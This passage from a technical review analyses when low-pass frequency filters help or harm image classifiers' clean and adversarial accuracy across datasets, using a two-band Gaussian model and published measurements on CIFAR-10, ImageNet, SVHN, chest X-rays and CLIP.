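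Wei and colleagues also used each image's response to software-made corruptions to predict whether the classifier would fail on it when it was photographed again. The fifth of images ranked most at risk contained 67% of the failures under mild screen capture, compared with 58% when they ranked images by the classifier's confidence on the clean version. Corruptions can therefore help identify fragile images, even though a model's average score on corrupted images is a poor guide to its performance on natural shifts.

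It is also hard to estimate how much accuracy a classifier loses on shifted images when those images have no labels. Yu and colleagues tested ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on unlabelled images, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. The methods worked on corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts. An engineer who wants to know how accurate a classifier will be at a new hospital still needs labelled images from that hospital.

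Identifying the cause of a drop in score requires an intervention. Gao and colleagues could attribute the drop to the decision threshold because the score recovered when they changed the threshold without changing the network. The same caution applies to blur, the simplest low-pass filter. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on artificially blurred images was among the better predictors of accuracy on newly collected datasets, but models trained on blurred images did not gain substantial effective robustness on those datasets.

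## Theory: when a fixed cutoff should carry over

A model simple enough to solve by hand shows how the same filter can protect a classifier on one dataset and harm it on another. The numbers are invented, but the model's components are standard. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), for example, studies two classes that have Gaussian distributions with opposite means, for which the most accurate classifier is linear.

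### A model with two frequency bands

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let each frequency coefficient of the image be

x_k = y·μ_k + σ_k·n_k

where n_k is standard Gaussian noise, independent for every k. The signal μ_k is half the distance between the two class averages at that frequency, and σ_k measures how much images of one class vary there. A filter keeps a set S of coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The most accurate classifier for what remains adds up the coefficients with weights w_k = μ_k/σ_k² and takes the sign of the sum. A frequency that hardly varies within a class therefore gets a large weight even if its signal is small.

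Define two sums over the retained set:

A = Σ μ_k²/σ_k² and B = Σ μ_k²/σ_k⁴

For an image of class +1, the weighted sum has mean A and variance Σ w_k²σ_k², which is also A. With Φ again the cumulative normal distribution, the sum has the right sign with probability

clean accuracy = Φ(√A)

An adaptive attacker may change the image by a Euclidean length of at most ε. If the transform is scaled to preserve length, the same limit applies to the coefficients. The most damaging change points directly against the weights and lowers the sum by ε times their length, which is √(Σ w_k²) = √B. Dividing by the standard deviation √A gives

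robust accuracy = Φ(√A − ε√(B/A))

Suppose two datasets, named vehicles and fabrics after the earlier example, each have one coefficient in each band. The filter removes the high band, the experimenter fits a new classifier to each dataset, and ε = 0.3.

| | Low band | High band | Clean, unfiltered | Clean, filtered | Robust, unfiltered | Robust, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | μ = 2, σ = 1 | μ = 0.2, σ = 0.1 | 99.8% | 97.7% | 76% | 96% |
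| Fabrics | μ = 0.5, σ = 1 | μ = 1, σ = 0.5 | 98% | 69% | 93% | 58% |

For vehicles, the low and high bands each contribute 4 to A, but the low band contributes 4 to B and the high band contributes 400. Removing the high band lowers √A from 2.83 to 2 and the attack term ε√(B/A) from 2.13 to 0.3. For fabrics, the high band contributes 4 of the 4.25 units of A, so removing it removes nearly everything that distinguishes the classes.

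An attack that ignored the filter would hide some of this damage, because robust accuracy on filtered fabrics would appear to be 68%.

### The condition for transfer

Let A and B be the sums over all frequencies, and A_S and B_S the sums over those that the filter keeps. The filter raises robust accuracy when

ε·(√(B/A) − √(B_S/A_S)) > √A − √A_S

The left side is what the attacker loses, and the right side is what the classifier loses by discarding information. B/A is an average of 1/σ_k², weighted by each frequency's contribution to A. The filter therefore helps only if the removed frequencies vary less within each class than the retained ones and don't contain too much of the information about the label.

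For vehicles, the inequality holds for any budget above 0.14. For fabrics, it holds only above 1.63, and at that budget both classifiers are right on just 13% of attacked images, so the filter offers no useful protection. A filter transfers as a defence if the target's μ_k and σ_k satisfy the inequality at the given budget. It preserves clean accuracy if A_S is still large on the target, and neither condition can be worked out from the source.

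If σ is the same at every frequency, as in the Gaussian model of *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, B/A is the same for every retained set. The left side of the inequality is then zero, so no filter can help. Any benefit from filtering therefore comes entirely from differences in σ across frequencies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) takes a similar view, using another Gaussian model to trace vulnerability to a mismatch between the data's covariance and the Euclidean distance that limits the attacker.

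Comparing the average power of two datasets at each frequency is not enough to check the condition. Power in this model is μ_k² + σ_k², which is 0.05 for the vehicles' high band. A band with μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.218 has the same power but contributes only 0.05 to A, while the vehicles' band contributes 4. So two datasets can have the same power spectrum even when one has half its information above the cutoff and the other has almost none there.

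Natural shift is a separate question, because there the experimenter usually keeps the old classifier. If its weights w_k come from the source and the new images have values μ′_k and σ′_k, its clean accuracy is

Φ(Σ w_k μ′_k / √(Σ w_k² σ′_k²))

Suppose someone trains a classifier on vehicles and a new camera adds grain, raising σ in the high band from 0.1 to 0.5. The filter then raises accuracy from 78% to 97.7%. If fog instead raises σ in the low band from 1 to 4, the filter lowers accuracy from 83% to 69%. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In this model, a classifier retrained on the target never gains clean accuracy from the filter, because removing frequencies can only reduce A. The filter can therefore improve accuracy under natural shift only when the classifier is carried over and its weights no longer suit the images.

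A filter can also do no harm if it removes only frequencies that are absent from the data. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, analysed linear regression on DCT coefficients, with some frequencies absent from the data. Every choice of weights on the absent frequencies fits the data equally well. Among the perfect fits, the worst-case loss under a Euclidean perturbation budget ε is ε²‖w‖²/2, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so nonzero weights on the absent frequencies only add vulnerability. Gradient descent leaves those weights at their random starting values because the training images give them no gradient.

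*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proves a similar result for two-class problems in which only k of d dimensions carry data. Gradient descent can produce a classifier that is optimal on clean data but fails under a perturbation of order 1/√(d − k), which shrinks as the number of empty dimensions grows. A low-pass filter that deletes only empty frequencies would remove this weakness without discarding any signal. But Ma and colleagues expect the irrelevant frequencies to differ between datasets and to be more numerous in larger images. A cutoff placed just above one dataset's useful range may therefore remove useful frequencies from another.

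### Converting a cutoff between image sizes

Experimenters often enlarge small images to fit a network built for 224-pixel input. Enlarging a 32-pixel image to 224 pixels adds no detail. The original content still ends at 16 cycles per image, and smooth interpolation leaves only faint traces above that. A low-pass cutoff of 40 cycles per image (40/224, or about 0.179 cycles per pixel) therefore barely changes the image.

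| Images | Original content ends at | Cutoff of 40 cycles per image | Cutoff of 0.179 cycles per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native 224 pixels | 112 cycles per image | Removes content from 40 to 112 | The same filter |
| 32 pixels, enlarged to 224 | 16 cycles per image | Removes almost no content | The same filter |
| Native 32 pixels | 16 cycles per image | Removes nothing | Removes content from about 6 to 16 |

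Tuning this cutoff on native photographs and then testing it on enlarged CIFAR-10 images will show almost no loss of clean accuracy. Any cutoff well above 16 cycles per image would do as well, so this result is not by itself evidence that the tuned cutoff transfers.

The filter's effect under attack depends on whether the attacker perturbs the image before or after enlargement. The enlarged image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 coefficients per colour channel, of which about 1,024 hold original content. The rest resemble the empty frequencies that Ma and colleagues describe, and an attacker who perturbs the enlarged image can use them. A square mask with a cutoff of 40 cycles per image keeps 6,241 coefficients, so it removes most of these but leaves about 5,200 that the classifier doesn't need and an adaptive attacker can exploit. If the attacker has to perturb the 32-pixel original, the filter removes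 almost none of the perturbation.

A Euclidean budget needs converting too. Enlarging an image sevenfold turns each pixel into 49, so distances between images grow about seven times. In the two-band model, this multiplies every μ_k and σ_k by seven, which leaves clean accuracy unchanged but gives a budget of ε the effect that ε/7 had before. If the vehicles are enlarged and ε stays at 0.3, robust accuracy is 99.4% without the filter and 97.5% with it. The filter previously added 20 points, but here it lowers robust accuracy by about two, although it still separates the same two bands. A limit on the change per pixel doesn't need this conversion.

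### Spectral bias and simplicity bias

The two-band model assumes the classifier has the best possible weights for clean images. Real networks learn their weights gradually, and this process favours some solutions over others. The best-known example is spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) analyzes ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. The paper proves that the Fourier transform of this function falls off quickly with frequency k. For a network with d inputs, it falls as k^(−d−1) in almost all directions and as slowly as k^(−2) in a few. The theorem holds for any width and depth, but it describes what a network can easily represent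 and does not by itself determine the order in which the network learns different frequencies.

Rahaman and colleagues offered an argument and experiments in support of this. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, and it learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) attributes this preference to the small share of parameter settings that can express high frequencies. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) observed the same order of learning in classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, and derived it for an idealised network.

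The frequency in these results is response frequency, which Xu and colleagues use to mean how rapidly the network's output changes as the input changes. They explicitly distinguish it from frequency within an image, so the results don't imply that networks learn coarse shapes first, or that a low-pass filter keeps what they rely on. For example, a score that rises steadily with the strength of a fine checkerboard pattern is about as smooth as a function can be, even though the pattern has the highest frequency an image can hold. The linear classifier for fabrics is equally smooth and depends mostly on the high band.

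He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, point out that researchers often confuse the two. They argue that the dataset determines which image frequencies a network learns first. These are probably low in most real datasets, because low frequencies dominate the images. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found a link of this kind in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, whose spectral bias was sensitive to the low frequencies common in natural images. Other datasets may have different frequency content, so a fixed cutoff is not guaranteed to carry over to them.

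Simplicity bias is the tendency to rely on features that separate the classes by a simple rule, even when a more complicated rule would predict better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2020 proof of this bias by Shah and colleagues. The proof uses a small network and artificial data with two features. A single threshold on the first feature separates the classes. On the second feature, one class lies in the middle and the other class lies on both sides of it. The product of label and feature value determines the direction of each weight update. This product always has the same sign for the simple feature, so the updates add up, while its sign varies for the complicated feature, so the updates partly cancel. The network therefore comes to depend on the simple feature.

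This proof does not involve frequency, and a simple feature may be coarse or fine. According to Şirin and colleagues, the simple features in images of tissue, textiles and terrain come from low-frequency shading and camera effects, while higher frequencies predict the class better. If they are right, a low-pass filter on such data keeps the misleading features and removes the more useful detail.

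### How a dataset's statistics shape sensitivity

Other results concern image frequency directly. Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, derived training equations for a two-layer convolutional network without nonlinear units. Its first layer applies one kernel, a pattern of weights as large as the image. Let K_j be the squared strength of frequency j in the kernel, φ_j the strength of that frequency in a pattern that distinguishes the classes, s the strength of the whole pattern in the data, and a the amount the network has learned so far. Then approximately

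growth rate of K_j ∝ K_j · φ_j · (s − a)

Growth is exponential at first. If one frequency is twice as strong in the pattern as another and both start equal, the weaker grows only about 32-fold in the time the stronger grows a thousandfold. Growth stops as a approaches s, and the network then uses mainly the dominant frequencies, whether high or low. The derivation assumes small random starting weights, slow learning, images that vary little within a class, and patterns that share no frequencies. In experiments with four CIFAR-10 classes, linear networks that broke some of these assumptions still used mainly the dominant frequencies. Deep nonlinear networks learned the same patterns in stages but seemed to learn other structure too.

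In the two-band model, the distinguishing pattern is μ. Under Pinson's equation, the growth of the weights would therefore depend on μ_k, whereas the most accurate weights are μ_k/σ_k². The vehicles have ten times more signal in the low band than in the high band, so a network trained this way would largely neglect the high band and need the filter less. A network trained on fabrics would rely mainly on the band that the filter removes. The comparison is loose because images in the two-band model vary considerably within each class.

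Variation within the training data matters more directly when developers penalise large weights, a common practice called weight decay. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, proved that for linear convolutional networks this penalty amounts to one on each frequency separately, which pushes harder towards using few frequencies as the network gets deeper. For a single layer with nearly uncorrelated frequencies, the penalty multiplies each weight by

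1 / (1 + λ/τ_k)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and τ_k the variance of the training images at frequency k. Frequencies that barely vary lose most of their weight, and these are the ones that made the vehicle classifier vulnerable.

In the two-band model, a penalised least-squares fit gives weights proportional to μ_k/(σ_k² + λ). With λ = 0.13, clean and robust accuracy on vehicles are 98.4% and 96.2%, both slightly higher than with the filter. The same λ gives 98.0% and 93.0% on fabrics, where the filter severely reduced accuracy. The penalty carries over because the fit adjusts its weights to each dataset, while a fixed cutoff removes the same band from every dataset. These figures don't show how to defend real networks, which attacks still defeat easily even though developers commonly train them with weight decay.

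Godfrey and colleagues tested their predictions on nonlinear networks and found that sensitivity often followed the frequency content of the training images. The predictions could fail for networks with residual connections, which let signals skip layers and are standard in modern architectures. They also failed under contrastive training, which uses no labels and trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images.

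Contrastive training might behave differently. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) proves that, for certain simple alterations and for images whose statistics are the same at every position, an optimal output measures the power at a set of frequencies and divides the power at each frequency by its average over the dataset. Such an output is most sensitive at the frequencies where images have the least power, whereas weight decay has the opposite effect in Godfrey's linear networks. Two networks trained on the same photographs by different methods may therefore need different cutoffs, so any test of transfer between datasets has to keep the training method fixed.

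### Where the model stops applying

The assumption that coefficients are independent and Gaussian is more realistic than it looks. Torralba and Weiss cite a theorem that the Fourier coefficients of images with position-independent statistics approach pairwise independent Gaussians as the images grow, and they found this roughly true of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. But if a class has the same statistics at every position, its average image is a uniform grey and μ_k is zero for every pattern of stripes, which undermines another part of the model. Real fabrics differ in how strong their stripes are rather than where the bright ones fall, so a linear classifier on raw coefficients could not tell them apart.

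For such classes, μ_k has to represent the signal in some computed quantity, such as the strength of each frequency, and √B no longer gives the exact effect of an attack. The argument about clean accuracy still holds, because if a filter deletes the only frequencies at which two classes differ, no classifier can recover the difference.

The independence assumption also leaves out one way that filtering at test time can reduce accuracy. In the model, deleting one coefficient does not change the best weights on the others, so a classifier trained on unfiltered images loses no accuracy from being unfamiliar with filtered ones. Real networks probably do lose some accuracy this way, as the CIFAR-10 results on blurred images suggested. A convolutional network also cannot set the weight on each frequency separately. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) shows that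 layers with small kernels respond similarly to neighbouring frequencies, so a network that relies on frequencies just below a cutoff will tend to respond to those just above it too.

The Euclidean budget is another simplification, since many experiments limit the change to each pixel instead. In *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019) measure how much of a perturbation can pass through a projection, such as a hard-edged frequency filter. Under a Euclidean limit, some perturbation always passes at full length, whichever frequencies the filter keeps. Under a per-pixel limit δ, the longest change that can pass lies between δ and δ√n for an image of n pixels, depending on the projection. A low-pass filter that keeps the average brightness reaches the maximum, δ√n, because an attacker can brighten every pixel by δ and the filter will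 leave that change intact. Any protection must therefore come from the classifier being less sensitive to the changes that pass.

For nonlinear networks, the nearest equivalent of the weights w_k is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each input. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, proved that for any differentiable model, the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to pixels is the gradient with respect to frequencies. For a very small Euclidean budget, an adaptive attack can therefore change the loss by about ε times the length of the gradient over the retained frequencies, just as it lowered the linear score by ε√B. But the gradient differs from image to image. It also depends on the architecture, the training method and the dataset, a dependence that Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021)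 also measured in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. Checking the transfer condition for a real network therefore requires measurements on the target images.

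## Measurements of which frequencies classifiers depend on

Researchers have tested which frequencies affect trained classifiers' predictions in several ways. Some compute the gradient at each frequency, some confine noise or an attack to a narrow band, and others delete frequencies and record the change in accuracy. A gradient shows how much a small change at one frequency would alter the output, whereas deletion shows whether the network can still classify images accurately without that frequency.

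### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Maiya and colleagues compared CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a collection of 64-pixel photographs in 200 of ImageNet's classes. They attacked ResNet-18 networks with PGD, computed the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the perturbation, and averaged its DCT over the validation images. Without adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies, while the TinyImageNet and ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low to middle frequencies. Adversarial training shifted sensitivity to lower frequencies on CIFAR-10, but on the other two datasets it only narrowed a range that was already low. Earlier researchers had seen the shift on CIFAR-10 and assumed it was a general effect of adversarial training.

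The team then restricted the attack to one frequency at a time. At each step of PGD, they took the DCT of the gradient, set every coefficient except the chosen one to zero, and transformed the result back before changing the image. Under a limit on the change per pixel, the attack uses only the sign of each value, so part of the perturbation leaks into other frequencies, which does not happen under a Euclidean limit. High-frequency attacks did more damage to the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, while low-frequency attacks did more damage to the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum without changing the overall pattern.

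For the deletion test, Maiya and colleagues divided 64 DCT frequencies into four bands of 16. They trained networks while setting a random share of one band to zero, then tested them on complete images. Zeroing 90% of the lowest band lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Zeroing nearly all of the highest band made little difference except on CIFAR-10.

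These losses rank the bands by importance but only roughly indicate what a filter would do. A filter always removes the same frequencies, but when frequencies are removed at random, the network may still be exposed to most of the band during training. Part of the loss may also come from training on incomplete images and testing on complete ones.

Image size might also explain the contrast between datasets. Maiya and colleagues' frequency bands are fixed in cycles per pixel, so the lowest band extends to between 56 and 70 cycles per image on a 224-pixel photograph but only to between 8 and 10 on a CIFAR-10 image. They therefore trained new networks on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and found similar behaviour, which makes size an unlikely cause. They also found similar behaviour with VGG-16, an older convolutional network. However, the datasets also differ in their number of classes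 (10, 200 and 1,000), and the usual ResNet-18 for large photographs shrinks the image fourfold in its first layers, which may make it less sensitive to fine detail.

The difference between datasets also affected training. Maiya and colleagues varied how much of the perturbation in adversarial training went to low frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, more weight on low frequencies raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, although robust accuracy on ImageNet fell steeply at a weight of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose at first and then fell steeply. A weight tuned on one of these datasets could therefore work poorly on another.

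### Two datasets of the same size

*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues, 2021) compares CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Both datasets have 32-pixel colour images in ten classes, which removes two of the differences above, but the team used a different architecture for each.

As the filters applied to the test images grew stronger, the SVHN network kept its accuracy longer under low-pass filtering, and the CIFAR-10 network kept it longer under high-pass filtering. Networks trained on filtered images showed the same contrast, so it reflects which frequencies carry information about the labels, not just how unfamiliar filtered images are. A further test added noise at single frequencies, the method behind Yin and colleagues' Fourier heat maps. The CIFAR-10 network made errors with both low-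 and high-frequency noise, while the SVHN network made them mainly with low-frequency noise.

Bernhard and colleagues then trained networks to rely on low frequencies by minimising

L = E(x, y) + λ·‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖²

where E is the ordinary classification loss, f(x) the vector of class scores, x_low the low-pass filtered image and λ the strength of the constraint. The second term penalises a network for scoring an image and its filtered copy differently. Under PGD with full knowledge of the network and a limit of 0.03 per pixel, the constraint gave no robustness on CIFAR-10 but a robust accuracy of 41% on SVHN.

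The two-band model offers an explanation for why learning to ignore high frequencies would help more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. SVHN has little label information at high frequencies, so a network loses little by ignoring them, while CIFAR-10 has useful information across the spectrum. The sensitivity measurements alone suggest the opposite, because the CIFAR-10 network was the one sensitive to high frequencies and so seemed to have more to gain from learning to ignore them.

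Attacks can also shift to other frequencies. CIFAR-10 networks trained on low-pass filtered images became less sensitive to high-frequency noise, but perturbations computed against one of them were mostly low-frequency. Bernhard and colleagues also found that perturbations computed on networks trained only on the highest frequencies seldom fooled an ordinary network. Attacking the ordinary network effectively required a wider range of frequencies.

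### Frequency shortcuts

An average over a whole dataset can hide differences between classes. A frequency shortcut is a narrow set of frequencies that a model relies on because they predict the label in its training data, though not necessarily elsewhere. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues first studied such shortcuts with artificial images in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023). In each of four datasets, one of the four classes contained frequencies from a single band. A ResNet-18 learned to recognise that class first, whether its band was the lowest or the highest.

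They then searched for shortcuts in ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from its images, recorded how much the network's loss rose, and kept the 5% of frequencies with the largest increases. They then removed all other frequencies from the test images of all ten classes. If the network still recognised the class and also assigned many images from other classes to it, they counted those frequencies as a shortcut.

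A ResNet-18 recognised 96% of complete zebra images and 80% when only 5% of the frequencies remained. It also labelled 12% of the filtered non-zebra images as zebras. Zebra images have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and the network confidently labelled a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra. The same procedure found no shortcut for wagons, and accuracy on them fell from 80% to zero.

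To test the network on other data, the team collected drawings, paintings, toys and other renditions of ten related classes. Fishing vessels replaced container ships, for which the network also had a shortcut, and horses replaced zebras. The network labelled 43% of the fishing vessels as container ships but only 3% of the horses as zebras. The average for the ten classes was 37%. The horse result is hard to interpret because even a person would label a horse as a zebra only for lack of a better option.

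Training a network to avoid one shortcut can lead it to learn another. When Wang and colleagues trained the network on images with altered textures, its average score on the renditions rose to 49%. But when they kept only the top 5% of frequencies for Siamese cats in the images, this network recognised 98% of the Siamese cats and also labelled 55% of the other images as Siamese cats.

Removing one frequency at a time is slow, and it misses frequencies that matter only in combination. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) estimates that it would take 354 days on the full ImageNet and presents a search that takes about nine days. The search divides the spectrum into large patches, tries many random selections of 60% of them, and keeps the selections that let the network classify a given class best. It then repeats this with smaller patches within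 those selections. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain.

A class counts as a shortcut class if the network recognises more than a chosen share of its images from that remnant. At a 50% threshold, the search found 22 such classes for ResNet-18, 33 for ResNet-50, 54 for a vision transformer and 142 for CCT, which combines convolution with a transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to all the others, while a convolutional network starts with small neighbourhoods of pixels and combines them into larger regions.

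Networks classified shortcut classes more accurately than other classes on ImageNet-V2, on corrupted ImageNet images and under a one-step gradient attack. They classified shortcut classes less accurately than others on ImageNet-R, with little difference on ImageNet-Sketch. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that most of the shortcuts correspond to texture, which renditions often lack.

The comparison has weaknesses. Classes that a network can recognise from 5% of the frequencies may be easy, which would explain the higher accuracy on photographs but not the lower accuracy on renditions. The one-step attack is also much weaker than PGD. In the most extreme case, ResNet-18 recognised 66% of complete window-screen images but 94% of the filtered ones. An image reduced to a few frequencies tends to show regular stripes or grids, so the filtered images may have looked like window screens. The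 2025 criterion does not count false positives, so it cannot rule this out.

Shortcuts are hard to remove with an ordinary filter because they can span more than one frequency band. The sets found in 2023 included both low and high frequencies. When the 2025 team repeated its search on CIFAR-10, it found different frequencies that produced similar visible patterns. In Şirin and colleagues' texture images, the shortcuts were in coarse shading, which a low-pass filter keeps.

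A low-pass filter that removes a texture shortcut will probably reduce accuracy on new photographs, where the texture still predicts the class. It may reduce accuracy less on drawings, which already lack the texture. Accuracy on drawings would rise only if the network used shapes instead, and a filter added only at test time cannot train it to do so.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

The frequencies that an attack exploits may also depend on the architecture. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, then passed the attacked images through low-pass filters of increasing width. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to about 40% as the filter admitted more of the image, then fell to zero as it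 also admitted the perturbation's higher frequencies. For transformers, the decline began at lower frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks act mainly at middle to high frequencies in convolutional networks and at low to middle frequencies in transformers.

They also swapped frequencies between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. Middle and high frequencies from the attacked images caused most of the accuracy loss in an ordinary ResNet-18, while low and middle frequencies did so after adversarial training. This agrees with Maiya and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10.

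Self-attention, the operation that relates a transformer's patches to one another, may be one reason for the difference. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter, weakening high frequencies from layer to layer.

Image size is another possible reason. The transformers that Chen and colleagues used normally take 224-pixel input, but the paper does not give the input size. If they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels, all the original content would lie in the lowest seventh of the frequency range. The "low to middle" frequencies for a transformer could then include all the "high" frequencies for a convolutional network given the original image.

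Chen and colleagues suggest that removing middle and high frequencies can make convolutional networks less vulnerable to attack. The 40% peak is weak evidence for this because they computed the attack before applying the filter, so the attack was not adaptive.

### X-rays with unusual spectra

Engineers can also check whether a classifier's errors are related to an image's spectrum. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) trained networks to detect three lung conditions on X-rays from one hospital collection and tested them on three other collections. They averaged the strength of each image's Fourier coefficients around rings of equal frequency, then grouped images whose averages fell off similarly with increasing frequency.

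Classifier performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes and class proportions, sometimes nearly twice as much. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH collection, AUROC was 0.835 overall but only 0.645 for the images with the most unusual spectra. Splitting the same collection by age, sex or viewing direction gave values between 0.824 and 0.863, so those splits did not show this weakness.

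The unusual images scored lower than average in seven of the nine combinations of condition and new collection, and higher in the other two. These groups combine clusters of fewer than ten images each, so individual results may be noisy. On new X-rays from the training collection, the unusual images were not much harder than the rest.

Halimi and colleagues measured the images' frequency content, not the networks' sensitivity to it. A different scanner, noise or image processing may produce an unusual spectrum, and the networks may have failed for another reason correlated with that spectrum. The method could help a hospital choose which images to check first, but it does not show which frequencies to remove or whether removing any would reduce the errors.

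### Two meanings of "low frequency"

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP is most sensitive to middle and high frequencies on ImageNet. This seems to contradict Maiya and colleagues, who found the greatest sensitivity at low to middle frequencies. Nie and colleagues measured how strongly CLIP's loss responded to the strength of each Fourier coefficient. They also searched each frequency band for the perturbation that most changed CLIP's internal representation of an image. Perturbations in the band from 0 to 30 had little effect, especially at budgets below 4/255. A low-frequency attack with a budget of about 16/255 did as much damage as a high-frequency attack with a budget of 2/255.

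The two papers use "low" for very different ranges. Maiya and colleagues number the 64 frequencies of an 8-by-8 DCT grid in zigzag order, starting with the average brightness, and call numbers 0 to 32 low. One step along the grid is 1/16 cycle per pixel, or 14 cycles per image at 224 pixels. The zigzag follows the grid's diagonals, so numbers 0 to 32 include the pattern six steps along one axis and the pattern seven steps along the other. "Low" therefore extends to at least 84 cycles per image in one direction and 98 in the other. Nie and colleagues use "low" for 0 to 30 in Fourier coordinates, which most naturally means cycles per image.

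*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a third scale, which divides the spectrum into octaves, bands in which the highest frequency is twice the lowest. The table converts the three scales to cycles per 224-pixel image and gives the approximate share of all Fourier or DCT coefficients in each range, assuming that Nie's low band is a disc.

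| Study | Name of the range | Cycles per image | Share of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | Low | 0 to at least 84 or 98, depending on direction | 52% |
| Nie and colleagues | Low | 0 to 30 | 5.6% |
| Shao and colleagues | Low | Below 3.5 | 0.1% |
| Shao and colleagues | "Human channel" | 28 to 56 | 15% |
| Shao and colleagues | High | 56 to 112 | 59% |

A horizontal pattern with 50 cycles per image therefore counts as low-frequency by Maiya's definition and middle-to-high by Nie's. If classifiers on ImageNet are most sensitive between about 30 and 84 cycles per image, both descriptions are correct.

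The studies also report sensitivity differently. Maiya and colleagues map it frequency by frequency, while Nie and colleagues also report totals for whole bands. For CLIP ViT-B/16, they find 11% of the gradient energy at low frequencies and 89% at middle to high ones, but they don't give the cutoff between the two. If it is 30 cycles per image, the low band contains 11% of the energy in 5.6% of the coefficients, so its average coefficient has about twice as much energy as one outside the band. With a cutoff of 40, the averages are almost equal. The 89% total therefore reflects the large number of middle and high frequencies more than a strong response to each one.

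Shao and colleagues' results support this explanation. They computed PGD perturbations for convolutional networks on ImageNet and summed the energy along rings of equal frequency. The totals were small at the lowest frequencies and grew towards the high ones, as Nie's did, although these were not CLIP models. Each octave contains about four times as many coefficients as the one below it, so an evenly spread perturbation would also give rising totals.

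Definitions and totals probably explain most of the conflict, but not why low-frequency attacks on CLIP are weak. If a network responded linearly, an 89-to-11 split of gradient energy would make the best attack above the cutoff about 2.8 times as effective as the best attack of the same Euclidean length below it. Nie and colleagues found an eightfold difference in budget. The two ratios are only roughly comparable, because their budget limits the change to each pixel and CLIP is not linear. Still, the gap suggests that CLIP tolerates low-frequency changes better than the energy totals imply.

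This may be a real difference between CLIP and Maiya's networks. CLIP ViT-B/16 is a transformer trained to match images with captions, while Maiya and colleagues mostly used convolutional networks trained on class labels. Torralba and Weiss's theory suggests that contrastive training, which CLIP uses, can increase sensitivity at frequencies where images have little power. To settle the question, both kinds of network would have to be measured on the same images and frequency bands.

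### From sensitivity to protection

Sensitivity measurements can predict part of a filter's effect, including how much a very small adaptive attack can still achieve below the cutoff. For CLIP, if a filter kept only the band with 11% of the gradient energy, an adaptive perturbation of the same Euclidean length would have about a third of the original effect (√0.11 ≈ 0.33), and tripling its length would restore the full effect. This estimate assumes that filtering doesn't change the gradient in the retained band. It no longer applies if the network is retrained on filtered images, because the sensitivity can then move to the retained frequencies, as it did in Bernhard and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

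An experimenter cannot tell from a sensitivity map how much the filter will reduce clean accuracy. In the two-band model, the classifier's sensitivity to a band is its weight, μ/σ². The weights in the low and high bands are 2 and 20 for vehicles, and 0.5 and 4 for fabrics, so the classifiers are ten and eight times as sensitive to the high band as to the low band. Yet removing the high band made the vehicle classifier more robust and the fabric classifier less robust. The results differ because the low band alone holds different amounts of label information in the two datasets. An experimenter can estimate this amount by filtering labelled target images and measuring accuracy.

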